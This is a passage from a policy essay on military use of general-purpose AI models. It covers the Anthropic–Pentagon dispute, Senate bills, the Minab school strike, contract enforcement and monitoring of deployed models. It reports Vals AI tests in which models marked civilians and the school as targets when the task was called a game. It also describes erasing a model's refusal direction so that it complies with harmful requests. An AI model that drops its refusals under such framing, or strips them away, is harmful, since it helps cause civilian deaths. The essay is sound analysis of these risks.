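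Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said no company would dictate "how we make operational decisions", according to PBS's *Anthropic cannot in good conscience accede to Pentagon's demands, CEO says*. That is the claim about operations, but he was defending a demand that Anthropic drop two terms of sale. Michael made that claim and also the one about terms of sale. He feared a refusal in mid-battle, and he complained that a company can't sell to the department and then not "let it do Department of War things".

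Even if that complaint is valid, a company can still turn down the contract. The Pentagon went further. Its officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to gain more power over Anthropic's products, and it blacklisted the company. Either step is hard to justify without claiming that a supplier has no right to refuse.

Some of the Pentagon's critics accept the claim about operations but reject the other. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University told DefenseScoop that a company which said "you have to play by our rules" would understandably cause trouble, but she saw nothing wrong with a company asking what the military was trying to do and how to help it do so safely. Rosen points out that the Pentagon could have ended Anthropic's contract or invited new bids. She adds that the Trump administration accepted the company's restrictions when it awarded the contract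 in July 2025, which makes it harder to say the company imposed them on an elected government.

The claim about operations seems right, but it isn't an argument against a limit that both sides agreed to in advance. It is a stronger objection when only one supplier is available, because the army can't easily reject that supplier's terms. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to find more suppliers, which it has since done.

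The claim about declining is weaker still for an individual researcher. Even countries that conscript soldiers often exempt conscientious objectors, and no Pentagon official has argued that a researcher must accept a defence job.

Michael doesn't think companies should always leave decisions to the law. In June he said they had a responsibility to be "careful and thoughtful" about models that others could turn into weapons, such as Anthropic's Mythos (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). His position is consistent only if companies may use their own judgment about other customers but not about the Pentagon.

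### Why supporters of the limits might want a law instead

In *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, Gantt (2026), a Harvard law student, agrees with both of Anthropic's limits and calls the blacklisting an abuse of power. He also accepts that the company had a legal right to set its terms. But he thinks the limits are "not Anthropic's to draw", because by setting them the company decides for the whole country what its military may do.

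He also thinks these limits are fragile, because a new chief executive or board could quietly drop them. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in June 2026, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion, and shareholders may not want to keep a principle that costs them contracts. Google dropped its own limits in 2025.

Gantt's most original argument is that private limits weaken the demand for public ones. He argues that if the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's terms, no legislator would have held a hearing and voters would have learned nothing about the administration's plans. He compares this with the 1970s, when a Senate investigation exposed domestic spying by the CIA and FBI, and Congress responded with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978.

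The events of 2026 partly support him. Anthropic's limits attracted little public attention while the Pentagon accepted them, and senators wrote bills about them after the dispute became public. But without the limits, there would have been no dispute. Private limits may delay a law while the government quietly accepts them, but they can apparently help to produce one if the government openly rejects them.

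Anthropic doesn't present its limits as a permanent substitute for legislation. According to Pirate Wires, Amodei said the law had not "caught up" and that, for now, his company was among those seeing the technology "on the front line". He and Gantt both want Congress to act, but they disagree about what a company should do until then.

### What "lawful" leaves open

Privacy law developed when following someone took a lot of work. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get records of a person's past movements from a phone company. In 2021 the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not think this ruling applied to location data it bought from brokers. A contract for "any lawful use" would let the agency give such data to an AI model as long as its interpretation of the ruling stood.

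Officials can also interpret the law in secret. From 2006 a secret court allowed the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, to collect records of nearly all Americans' phone calls, under a statute that covered records "relevant" to an investigation. The public found out in 2013, and in 2015 an appeals court ruled that the statute had never authorised the programme. For years, a supplier that had promised to support all lawful uses would have had to support this one, and its staff couldn't have challenged the legal opinion behind it because the opinion was secret.

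This is a good reply to Michael's claim that Congress makes the rules, because most of the public, and many legislators, didn't know what the rules meant in practice. It also supports Gantt's argument, since Congress ended the bulk collection soon after the public learned about it.

### Professions with stricter rules than the law

Doctors, too, refuse to do some things that elected legislatures have approved. Many American states allow execution by lethal injection, but the American Medical Association's ethics code tells doctors not to take part. In 2007 North Carolina's medical board threatened to discipline those who did. The state's supreme court ruled in 2009 that the board couldn't, because state law required a doctor to be present. The court didn't order any particular doctor to attend, though, so doctors were still free to refuse.

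In 2015, the American Psychological Association barred its members from taking part in national security interrogations after an investigation found that the association had colluded with US defence officials over interrogation policy. The military then withdrew psychologists from much of their work with detainees at Guantánamo Bay.

The comparison with doctors and psychologists supports individual AI researchers better than their employers. Doctors and psychologists have professional bodies that debate rules openly and apply them to every member, wherever they work. But AI safety researchers have no licence to lose and no professional body that could adopt such a code.

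A closer parallel to Anthropic is the drug company Pfizer, which in 2016 restricted distribution of its products to stop prisons using them in executions. Like Anthropic, Pfizer was a private supplier refusing to help with something that elected legislatures had authorised. States could still look for other drugs or use other methods, and it is hard to see why democracy required Pfizer to sell. But its refusal did not settle whether executions should be legal, and Anthropic's limits can't settle what the Pentagon may do with someone else's model.

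### Congress in 2026

By mid-June, Democratic senators had proposed at least five bills on military AI. Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would set design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The most influential bill was Chris Coons and Jack Reed's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee used much of its text, along with parts of a bill by Mark Kelly, in its draft of the annual defence bill. The committee's Republican majority accepted this language, and the committee approved the draft by 18 votes to 9, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Kelly voted against the draft despite the AI provisions, citing its $1.15 trillion cost.

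The Coons–Reed bill would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, under continuous human oversight. Operators would need to be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. According to Arms Control Today, the committee's draft also requires records of how systems select targets and a central record of failures and near misses.

Coons and Reed addressed Michael's missile and drone swarm scenarios by exempting certain defensive weapons from the bill's oversight and review rules. The exemption covers human-supervised weapons that fire at objects, not people, to stop an attack too fast or too large for normal procedures.

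They also allowed for weapons becoming more reliable. A weapon that nobody continuously monitors could qualify for an exemption if the defense secretary found it safer and more reliable than approved alternatives under continuous supervision. The secretary would have to notify the congressional defense committees, and any one of them could block the exemption by objecting within 30 days. Amodei's objection about reliability included no such test for when it should expire.

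The ban on lethal force is vaguer. It applies to autonomous weapons used without "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from Directive 3000.09. The bill sets out two levels, but they rank weapons by how much harm a failure could cause and don't specify what a person must do before an attack.

The surveillance ban covers warrantless monitoring, tracking or profiling of people in the United States, "regardless of the origin of the data used", which would include purchased records. But it ends with an exception for activities "in accordance with applicable provisions of law". As with the similar phrase in OpenAI's contract, a government lawyer could argue that this permits any surveillance that is already legal, including the analysis of purchased location records. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026*, a one-page summary by Coons and Reed (2026), says that the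 bill prohibits mass surveillance and doesn't mention this exception.

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the House Armed Services Committee wanted to extend limits on autonomous weapons to mission planning and target selection, which the Senate's ban on lethal force doesn't cover. But in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the House draft did not strengthen requirements for human control of the weapons themselves.

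Both versions met opposition for reasons unrelated to AI. Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version in July over the war with Iran. Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that the House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on July 22, under a rule that attached a disputed bill on voter identification. In late October, the Center for American Progress was still asking Congress to include AI limits in the final text, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

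Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse. Democrats, who won both houses in November, will then control what reaches the floor. They wrote most of these proposals, so a stronger version should have a better chance. President Trump could still veto it, and Congress would need two-thirds of each house to override him. In January 2021 Congress overrode his veto of that year's defence bill, but many Republicans would have to vote against him again.

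### What a sufficient statute would contain

A law could make private limits on weapons and surveillance largely unnecessary if it protected people at least as well as those limits do. The Coons–Reed bill includes some of the provisions such a law would need.

| What a statute would need | What the Coons–Reed bill has |
|---|---|
| A description of what a person must check before a lethal attack | "Appropriate levels of human judgment", with no minimum check |
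| The same duty when software picks targets and a person approves them | Reviews of AI tools, but a ban that covers only autonomous weapons |
| A ban on mass profiling from purchased data, for every agency | A ban with an exception for lawful activity, for the Pentagon only |
| Disclosure of how officials interpret the law | Legal reviews inside the Pentagon and an annual report to Congress |
| Inspectors who can stop a system and don't answer to those who want it | Duties for the operational testing office, but most approvals by the under secretary for research and engineering |

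The last row matters because Michael is currently that under secretary. The bill would also let him temporarily waive an updated legal review during a conflict. The testing office is more independent, but according to Arms Control Today, the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds.

If Congress filled these gaps, Anthropic could drop its two limits without leaving Americans less protected. People abroad would still have little protection from AI surveillance, since the bill's ban covers only people in the United States. A researcher who thinks a particular war is unjust would still have the same reason to refuse to help with it, because a statute can permit the government to act without requiring her to take part.

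## Whether the lines keep their meaning when one model serves every purpose

Most older lines separated acceptable objects or projects from unacceptable ones. Google employees who objected to Project Maven in 2018 could name the contract they wanted to end, and Google could end its part in the project by letting that contract lapse. John Forge could ask whether a design was for a weapon, and the physicists who boycotted the missile shield could tell from a grant's source whether it broke their pledge.

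People use the same general-purpose model in every project. An analysis from Fudan University describes how US military AI has moved from separate projects, such as image recognition or office automation, towards the leading general-purpose models. Many military uses of AI sound dull, and the US Defense Logistics Agency alone cites more than 200. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* warns that people who equate these uses with office software may overlook how they shape operations. A line now has to separate uses of the same model, and there is no sharp division between one use and the next.

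Civilian and military skills overlap too. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports tests of models on the work of a targeter, an intelligence analyst who works out who or what matters and locates it at a specific place and time. One task was to link social media accounts that belonged to the same person. An analyst would need two and a half hours just to read a typical case of about 37,000 words, while Claude Mythos Preview finished its assessment in about 11 minutes. On another task, working out where a photograph was taken, its median error was 37 kilometres, compared with 151 for the best human players of a similar online game.

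Anthropic also had models write flight software for simulated attack drones. Claude Opus 5 hit a parked, brightly coloured car in 80 percent of launches, but hit its target in only 20 percent across all settings, which included moving and camouflaged vehicles. The social media accounts were invented and the drones flew only in simulation, so real results might be worse. But a company could hardly remove the targeting skill without also losing the ability to read quickly, recognise places and write code, which nearly every customer wants.

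### From an intercepted call to a strike list

Suppose an enemy is firing rockets at a town from across a border, and a military headquarters wants to destroy the remaining rockets before the enemy can launch them. The headquarters runs one language model on a classified network. An officer sends the model six requests in an afternoon, and a commander decides what to attack.

A researcher who refuses all military work, or all classified work, would object before the first request. Someone who accepts only legal limits wouldn't object to any of the requests if the strike is lawful. The nuclear line doesn't apply unless someone later uses the same summaries to brief a nuclear commander. The other lines are harder to apply.

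| Request to the model | Line it crosses | Where holders of the lines would disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Translate 300 intercepted phone calls | None, if the callers are suspects | If the army recorded a whole district, this may be part of mass surveillance. The companies' limits cover Americans or "domestic" surveillance, and Turner's rule covers everyone but concerns profiling |
| Summarise the calls and a week of field reports | Possibly "testing but not targeting" | The summary mentions a grain depot that several callers visited at night. Some would call this finding a target, others ordinary intelligence |
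| Merge the summary with satellite images | "Testing but not targeting", on most readings | The model now places rockets at an exact spot. Anthropic's own evaluation calls such work targeting, but neither of its two limits covers it |
| Rank eight suspected sites | "Testing but not targeting", clearly | Google's contract asks for human oversight of target selection, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's limits don't mention it |
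| Draft a strike list with weapons and times | "Defence but not offence", judged by function | Someone who judges by the operation could call the strike defensive, because it protects a town |
| Check the list against the law of war | None by itself | Some would see a safeguard, others the last stage of targeting |

None of the requests crosses the line against fully autonomous weapons, because a commander approves the list. Whether they meet Alex Turner's stricter standard would depend on whether the commander independently judged each site. The line between advice and development doesn't apply to the officer's requests, only to any engineers who help her with them.

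The second request is the hardest to classify, because whether it counts as targeting can depend on the officer's wording. If she asks where the enemy might keep rockets, the depot will probably come first in the answer, but it may also appear in the sixth paragraph of a summary of the week. A rule against targeting would have to forbid the question about rockets and permit the request for a summary, so she could get round it by asking for the summary and reading down to the sixth paragraph.

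Civilians could make the first four requests too. A supermarket chain that wants to open shops abroad might have the same model translate customers' reviews, summarise local reports, compare them with satellite images of car parks and rank eight sites. A safety researcher who stops the model from inventing details in the supermarket's summaries also improves the officer's.

Testing is also hard to separate from targeting here. If the model gets each of the first four steps right 95 percent of the time, its errors are independent, and any error spoils the result, it will get all four right only 81 percent of the time. About seven of every 40 sites will then be wrong. A researcher who tested only the translations, to avoid working on targeting, would report 95 percent and miss most of the problem. In *Testing the Limits* (2026), Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and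 Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law, argue that testers should examine the whole arrangement, including the data, the operators, the chain of command and the pace of work. They add that companies' safety tests leave out the law of war. Tests that include it seem possible, since *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) evaluated language-model agents in military command against it.

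The legal check might tempt a researcher who would refuse the other five tasks. It would be a real safeguard, since flagging a clinic 60 metres from the depot could save the patients. But the same model drafted the list, and if it used an old map for the third request, it may use that map again for the sixth and miss the clinic both times. A commander who sees that the list has passed a legal check may also review it less carefully and sign it more readily.

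### General-purpose models in the war with Iran

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said on the record that "advanced AI tools" were helping his forces sift data in Iran and that people would always decide what to shoot, according to DefenseScoop. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the war. Most public information about Claude's role comes from journalists' unnamed sources.

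Press accounts agree that Claude worked with Maven, the targeting system built by the software company Palantir, but differ on what Claude did. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) notes that the Wall Street Journal reported Claude's use for target identification, intelligence assessments and simulated battles. The Washington Post's sources said that Maven and Claude together had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the smallest role for Claude, which scans and summarises documents, while Maven can suggest targets and help rank them.

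The uses of Claude described in these accounts range from the second request to the fourth in the imaginary headquarters. The accounts may describe different uses of the same system. But if well-connected reporters can't establish whether Claude was choosing targets or summarising documents, a researcher at Anthropic would probably struggle to find out too.

The question matters most for the school in Minab. On February 28, the first day of the war, a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School, which stood beside an Iranian naval base. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the strike killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, though other counts run as high as 175. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. The building had once belonged to the base, and satellite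 images showed that it was fenced off at some point between 2013 and 2016, but the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled it a military target. According to Egypt Independent, lawmakers say that investigators submitted a first version of their report in April and that Central Command has held on to it since. The Pentagon had still not published the findings when O'Connor wrote on November 26.

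Accounts of the cause have changed. In March, officials told the Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause, and Albergotti's sources blamed the people who had compiled the target list. Bloomberg's September investigation, summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), attributed more of the blame to AI. Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that the causes included overreliance on AI, old intelligence and staff cuts. An analyst had noticed the changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main database. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag out-of-date intelligence, and it didn't. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It later added a function to Maven that rechecks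 the intelligence behind a target.

These accounts are compatible, since people may have kept a bad record and then trusted software to catch the error. It is still unknown whether Claude or any other language model ever processed anything about the school. Truthdig's *Release the Minab Report* asks whether xAI's Grok was involved but does not answer the question.

If Bloomberg's account is right, none of the companies' limits would have helped, because a person presumably approved the strike and the software's failure was an omission. Shoker and Dorsey say that company red lines set "a remarkably low bar" because they focus on fully autonomous weapons and neglect the decision-support systems already in use. The Minab strike fits that criticism well. It is also a problem for the no-targeting line, because a researcher who held that line would have declined to build the check that Palantir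 added afterwards. However, US forces hit more than 1,000 targets that day, and software that prepared strikes so quickly left people less time to check them.

### What models do when someone asks them to find targets

If people can't reliably sort a model's uses, perhaps the model itself could refuse the forbidden ones. *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), by the testing company Vals AI, tested this on 14 models from eight developers. In one setting, models marked military targets in mostly artificial drone images. In another, they reported whether a drone's camera showed any people. Each time a model reported people, a simulated strike followed, and the model saw the results. The last setting used real satellite images of Minab from before the attack.

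Terrill's *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (2026) reports that about half of the models identified targets immediately and almost all did so when told it was for a game. Wilkins's *You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers* (2026) and EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026) give results for individual models.

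| Model and result | Plain request | Presented as a game |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 marked at least one target in a drone image | 36% of trials | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra marked at least one target in a drone image | 6% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 marked the Minab school | 69% | 72% |
| GPT-6 Astra marked the Minab school | 0% | 28% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol marked the Minab school | 0% | 41% |
| GPT-6 Luna marked the Minab school | 0% | 34% |

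The drone figures count any target, including legitimate ones such as tanks, though Vals AI found that models also often marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers. OpenAI's models may have scored zero on the school because they refused the task, not because they recognised a school, since they marked it fairly often when the task was presented as a game. Albergotti had written that AI would be unlikely to make the mistake people made at Minab. Opus 5.5's result counts against that, at least for a model with only the images. The older Claude Opus 4.6 marked the school in just 6 percent of trials, so a newer model isn't necessarily safer here.

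GPT-6 Astra's jump from 6 to 92 percent suggests that it can recognise a forbidden use and will usually refuse it, but it relies on the user to say what the use is. Models could also work out the use from its consequences, but only slowly, and a real army need not show them the consequences. *ИИ выбирает мирных жителей для ударов. Достаточно назвать войну игрой* (Antipov, 2026) describes a run in which Opus 5.5 stopped reporting people only after eight of its reports had led to simulated strikes. In one scenario it refused to continue in about 90 percent of runs, but in only about 20 percent when the researchers made the images look like a computer game.

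A model that always refused to look for military buildings in photographs couldn't have helped the journalists who established much of what the public knows about Minab. They compared satellite images and worked out where people had filmed videos of the attack.

Anthropic told the news site TechCrunch that the tests broke its rules and that it was developing more safeguards, while OpenAI said it was working on how its models handle drones. In September, Anthropic had announced new classifiers (programs that screen requests) to block surveillance and weapons misuse, but no classifier blocked any of Vals AI's requests in November. Better screening won't by itself solve the harder problem that what is allowed depends on the customer. Anthropic allowed the Pentagon some intelligence work that it forbids to other customers, so the same image and request could be acceptable from an officer and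 forbidden from a private user, and the image doesn't show which of them sent it.

Vals AI did not test how accurately the models would identify targets in a working weapon, and said the models were too slow for live targeting. It also did not ask them to decide on strikes, which they typically refuse to do. It tested commercial models, and a military version might refuse less.

### Whether safety research serves whoever gives the orders

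Safety research can serve military purposes just as the models can, even though it makes them safer. A method that makes a model follow a hospital's instructions will also make it follow a general's. It would also make the obedient AI bureaucracy that Barak feared in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* more dependable.

Findings about refusal can also be used to either increase or reduce it. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 openly available chat models and found that a single direction in each model's internal activity largely controlled whether it refused. Adding to the activity in that direction made the model refuse harmless requests, while erasing it made the model comply with harmful ones. Anyone with a full copy of a model could use such a method to get the low refusal rates that the Pentagon asked OpenAI for.

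The argument is weaker for some other safety research. Methods for detecting deception protect nearly everyone, because a model with aims of its own is dangerous both to its operators and to the people they are fighting. Work that helps a model recognize when it is falsely told that a situation is a game protects people outside the headquarters more than anyone in it. Even so, this work gives power to whoever chooses what the model refuses.

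An alignment researcher therefore can't assume her work is peaceful just because it is about safety. This isn't a reason to stop the work, since hospitals need dependable models too.

### What a line can still govern

A safety researcher can choose whom she works for, what she is trying to achieve and what terms she accepts, even if she can't control what the technology can be used for. Similarly, an Arabic translator who works in a hospital but declines to work in an army interrogation room still makes a real choice, though both jobs use the same skill. Anthropic's rules already vary by customer.

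This reply works best when a researcher's work goes to one customer. If she improves a company's main model, she is working for all of its customers, including armed forces. She may not share the military's purpose, which would reduce her blame on Lepora and Goodin's account, but she can't say she didn't know the military was a customer. A model can also reach a military through another company's product, as Claude reached Central Command through Palantir's. Terms are useful only if somebody can monitor the model and shut it off.

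"Defence but not offence" loses the most meaning, because a general-purpose model has no specifically defensive or offensive function to inspect. "Testing but not targeting" loses nearly as much. A researcher can still use it to decide which jobs to turn down, but if she improves translations or summaries for everyone, those improvements can also be used in targeting. "Advice but not development" has a similar weakness, since anyone who develops the commercial model is also developing the military one. The limit on mass surveillance keeps somewhat more of its meaning. A single request may look innocent, but someone who can see all the requests could detect a pattern in thousands about people who aren't suspects.

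The ban on fully autonomous weapons and the narrow nuclear ban both keep their meaning because they concern whether a person decides on each attack, whatever the model did beforehand. Both leave out most of what general-purpose models do for armed forces, including everything reporters have described Claude doing in Iran. The law also keeps its meaning because it applies to the attack, not the software.

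Among the lines that permit some military work, refusing classified work loses the least meaning, because a network is either classified or it isn't. Refusing all military work is just as clear to someone choosing an employer, but a researcher at a company that sells the same model to everybody would probably have to leave to keep to it.

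## Whether the lines can be enforced

Refusing classified work is also the easiest line to enforce, because a supplier that never delivers a model to a secret network doesn't have to monitor its use there. Limits on how a model is used are much harder to enforce once it is on such a network.

Suppose a company's contract forbids mass surveillance of Americans. An intelligence officer buys phone-location records and asks the company's model to list everyone who attended three protests, with a note on each person's job and friends. The model writes 5,000 profiles in an evening. The officer has broken the contract, but the people profiled don't know about it, and the company may not either.

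### What a supplier can do with a contract

If the company does find out, its options depend on the type of agreement it signed. Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which sets out standard clauses and a procedure for disputes. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) explains that a supplier under these rules typically has to keep working while it pursues a claim, and that the remedy is usually money. The government can also order changes to the work or end the contract for its own convenience.

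An "other transaction" agreement is exempt from the ordinary procurement rules. Congress lets the Pentagon use these agreements for research and prototypes, partly to attract companies that rarely sell to the government. The law on contract disputes doesn't apply to them, so each side has only the protections it negotiated. A supplier with enough bargaining power could obtain the right to suspend its service as soon as it has evidence of a breach, which would be better than what the ordinary rules provide, but a weaker supplier could end up with almost no remedy.

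Anthropic's July 2025 award was an agreement of this kind, according to Tillipman. OpenAI didn't say which kind it signed in February 2026, but records Biddle obtained describe that classified deal as an expansion of the prototype agreement from the previous July, so it is probably an "other transaction" too.

Even a supplier that wins its claim may get very little. Damages compensate a company for its own losses, and in the protest example the model worked and the government paid for it. The 5,000 people were harmed, but they can't enforce a contract they didn't sign.

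The people in the 5,000 profiles might be able to sue the supplier on other grounds. *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, Alex Turner's draft for Google, cites a 2026 ruling in which a federal appeals court upheld a $42 million verdict against the contractor CACI over the torture of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. The prisoners couldn't sue the US government, but they could sue its contractor. No court has yet held an AI supplier liable in a similar way, and the people profiled would first have to learn that the profiles exist.

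The supplier's last resort is to end the contract. By then the officer has the profiles, and ending the contract also takes the model away from everyone who was using it properly. The supplier may not be able to withdraw the model at all. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready.

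Contracts are harder to enforce when a supplier reaches the military through another company. Claude reached classified networks through Palantir, so some of the relevant rights may be in Palantir's contract with the Pentagon and others in its contract with Anthropic. After a military raid, an Anthropic executive asked Palantir whether the troops had used Claude. The question alarmed the Pentagon, Scientific American reports, although Anthropic denied that asking it signaled disapproval.

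The Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, later listed Anthropic's question about the military's use of its model among his reasons for calling the company a supply-chain risk. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop the use, and Anthropic's chief executive had told the Pentagon he had no objection to it. A supplier that can't see how the military uses its model has to ask, and if officials treat the question as hostile, other suppliers have good reason not to ask.

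### What the contract records show

Biddle and The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted, on the Pentagon's contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. All four agreements have an "information sharing" provision for a two-way exchange of data. The exchange might help a supplier learn how well its model performs, but it doesn't necessarily reveal what officers use the model for. Even with this provision, Anthropic had no direct view of the military's use of Claude.

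The risk forecasts that the suppliers agreed to provide do not help detect a breach, because they concern what a future model might do rather than how the military uses it. Heidy Khlaaf also told Biddle that independent assessments would serve the public better.

The dispute over "minimal refusal rates" shows how hard it is for outsiders to establish what a contract says. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts. The Pentagon released a version numbered P00003 that contained the phrase, and a separate page showed that both sides had signed a version with that number on February 6. A government lawyer confirmed that the released document was the signed one. Hours later, after Biddle contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation, and within days said the document wasn't the final version. The lawyer promised the correct document but gave no date.

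OpenAI may well have rejected the phrase, since its denial is specific and the Pentagon supports it. But a journalist who sued for the contract with a legal organisation's help still couldn't read the binding text. Smaller deals can escape notice. Poulson reported in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that readers had to log in to a federal database to see a $3.5 million contract with the military's cyberwarfare command.

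### Turner's three tiers

Because a contract can't show a supplier what is happening, Turner's framework makes the permitted uses depend on where the model runs.

| Where the model runs | What the supplier can do | What Turner would permit there |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's own cloud | Monitor use continuously, update filters and suspend the service | Any use that meets his standards, including work related to targeting |
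| A private cloud at the customer's site, connected to the supplier | The same, while the connection stays open and the supplier's cleared staff have access | The same, if the contract guarantees the connection and the access |
| An air-gapped network | Nothing after delivery | Narrow models for approved tasks such as translation, transcription and predicting repairs |

In the first tier, the supplier's software could detect a single account producing thousands of profiles from location data. Staff with security clearances would investigate, and the supplier would have to be able to suspend the customer within 72 hours of having good reason to suspect a violation. The chief scientist and chief executive would decide whether to suspend the customer, and could restrict particular functions instead if a sudden suspension could endanger troops.

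For surveillance, 72 hours is probably fast enough to prevent most of the harm, since officers need time to act on profiles. It is slow for targeting, because US forces would strike about 1,000 targets in that time at the average pace of the first 38 days of the war with Iran.

The second tier is also hard to enforce if a customer blocks the supplier's monitoring. The framework requires the supplier to suspend the service within 15 days unless it regains access, but a customer that blocks monitoring by disconnecting the system also removes the supplier's means of suspending it. The supplier could build the system to stop by itself when it loses contact, but no commander would want it to shut down because a cyberattack had cut the connection.

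In the third tier, an officer could ask a general-purpose model for the 5,000 profiles and the supplier would never find out. Turner therefore wants to limit what the model can do before it leaves the company. Researchers would start with a general model, train a smaller one for a single task, and remove other abilities. Licences would last 12 months, and the company could refuse to renew them.

Removing an ability from a model is difficult because engineers who have the full model can often restore the ability with a little retraining. In 2025, Turner and several colleagues found that the removal was more durable if they trained a new model to imitate the altered one. Turner's framework allows recovery of the forbidden ability to remain possible, as long as getting a general-purpose model elsewhere would be more worthwhile.

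That standard is fairly easy to meet, because the Pentagon has several other suppliers and anyone can download a capable open model. Meeting it would keep the officer from using Google's technology to write the protest list, but the officer could use another company's model. That would be enough for a researcher who wants to avoid contributing to surveillance, but not for one who wants to prevent it.

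Turner's list of tasks for air-gapped networks also includes "planning", which is much broader than transcription. A model that can plan fuel deliveries to six bases must reason about routes, timing and priorities, and an officer could use that reasoning to plan a bombing campaign. If the review body approved planning as a single category, the restriction to narrow models would lose much of its value.

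### "Only API access"

Google managers tried to reassure employees that the military would get only API access. An API lets one program send requests to another. When a business uses a model through an API, its requests normally go to the supplier's data centre, where the supplier can scan them for misuse.

Turner objected that the phrase was misleading, because a commander on a secret mission wouldn't send his questions to Google. He guessed that Google instead delivers servers to a secure military data centre, where they answer requests from the military's own network. This would technically be API access, but no request would reach Google.

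His guess is plausible. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in May that the Pentagon would use several suppliers' products at Impact Levels 6 and 7, its categories for systems that hold classified information. Turner says such systems must stay isolated from commercial clouds. Even there, API access might stop the military from copying or retraining the model, but Google still wouldn't find out about the 5,000 profiles.

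OpenAI says its classified service is different because it runs only in the cloud, where the company can monitor it, update its filters and check that nobody crosses its limits. If so, it resembles Turner's second tier. But a contract that permits all lawful uses doesn't settle what happens if OpenAI's filters block one. Tillipman thinks the Pentagon's January strategy suggests that the lawful use should take priority over the filter. She also quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman telling employees that he hoped good models would keep the government willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them", which would mean the safeguards last only as long as the Pentagon tolerates them.

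### The evidence about a remote switch

The best evidence on what a supplier can do inside a classified system comes from Anthropic's lawsuit over its blacklisting. Michael had written that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's government business, swore in a declaration that it couldn't. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company also told an appeals court in April that it had no "kill switch".

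In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California concluded that Anthropic's limits on military use were purely contractual and that the company had no technical way to enforce them. According to the court, Anthropic hands over a finished model to the military or its contractor and can't access, alter or shut it down afterwards, or read the military's requests. The model doesn't change by itself. To update it, Anthropic must train a complete replacement, which the military and the cloud companies test before anyone uses it.

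Anthropic had an obvious reason to say all this, since it was defending itself against a charge of possible sabotage. But the government had just as strong a reason to prove the opposite and gave up trying. Michael declared on March 17 that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off. In a second declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk from future versions. By the summer, nobody in the case disputed that Anthropic lacked access.

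If an officer had used Claude to profile protesters, Anthropic would have learned of it only from someone inside the military or Palantir, or from the news.

Anthropic keeps some influence because the military will eventually want a better model, and the company can decline to supply one. The old copy will keep running, though, so withholding a new one can punish a breach but not stop it.

### Monitoring and outside audit

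The military's version of Claude has a monitor that gives each request a risk score. Anthropic can't see the scores, and the monitor can't block anything. Somebody inside the system could read the scores, though, so a contract could require the military to show them, along with the requests that scored worst, to a cleared auditor from outside the chain of command. This might allow checks for misuse without giving a company control over operations.

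Auditors could keep up with the monitor's flags if it made few mistakes. More than 1.3 million Pentagon staff have used its AI portal, GenAI.mil, according to SiliconANGLE. If each sent ten requests a day and the monitor wrongly flagged one in 10,000, auditors would get 1,300 false alarms daily. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take about 14 full-time staff. If the monitor wrongly flagged one in 1,000, it would take about 140. Users have also built hundreds of thousands of AI agents, which can send requests much faster than people.

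Auditors would face the same secrecy from the military and its suppliers that hampers testers. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, says that even the Pentagon may lack the data to monitor suppliers' systems properly, because the suppliers keep them proprietary.

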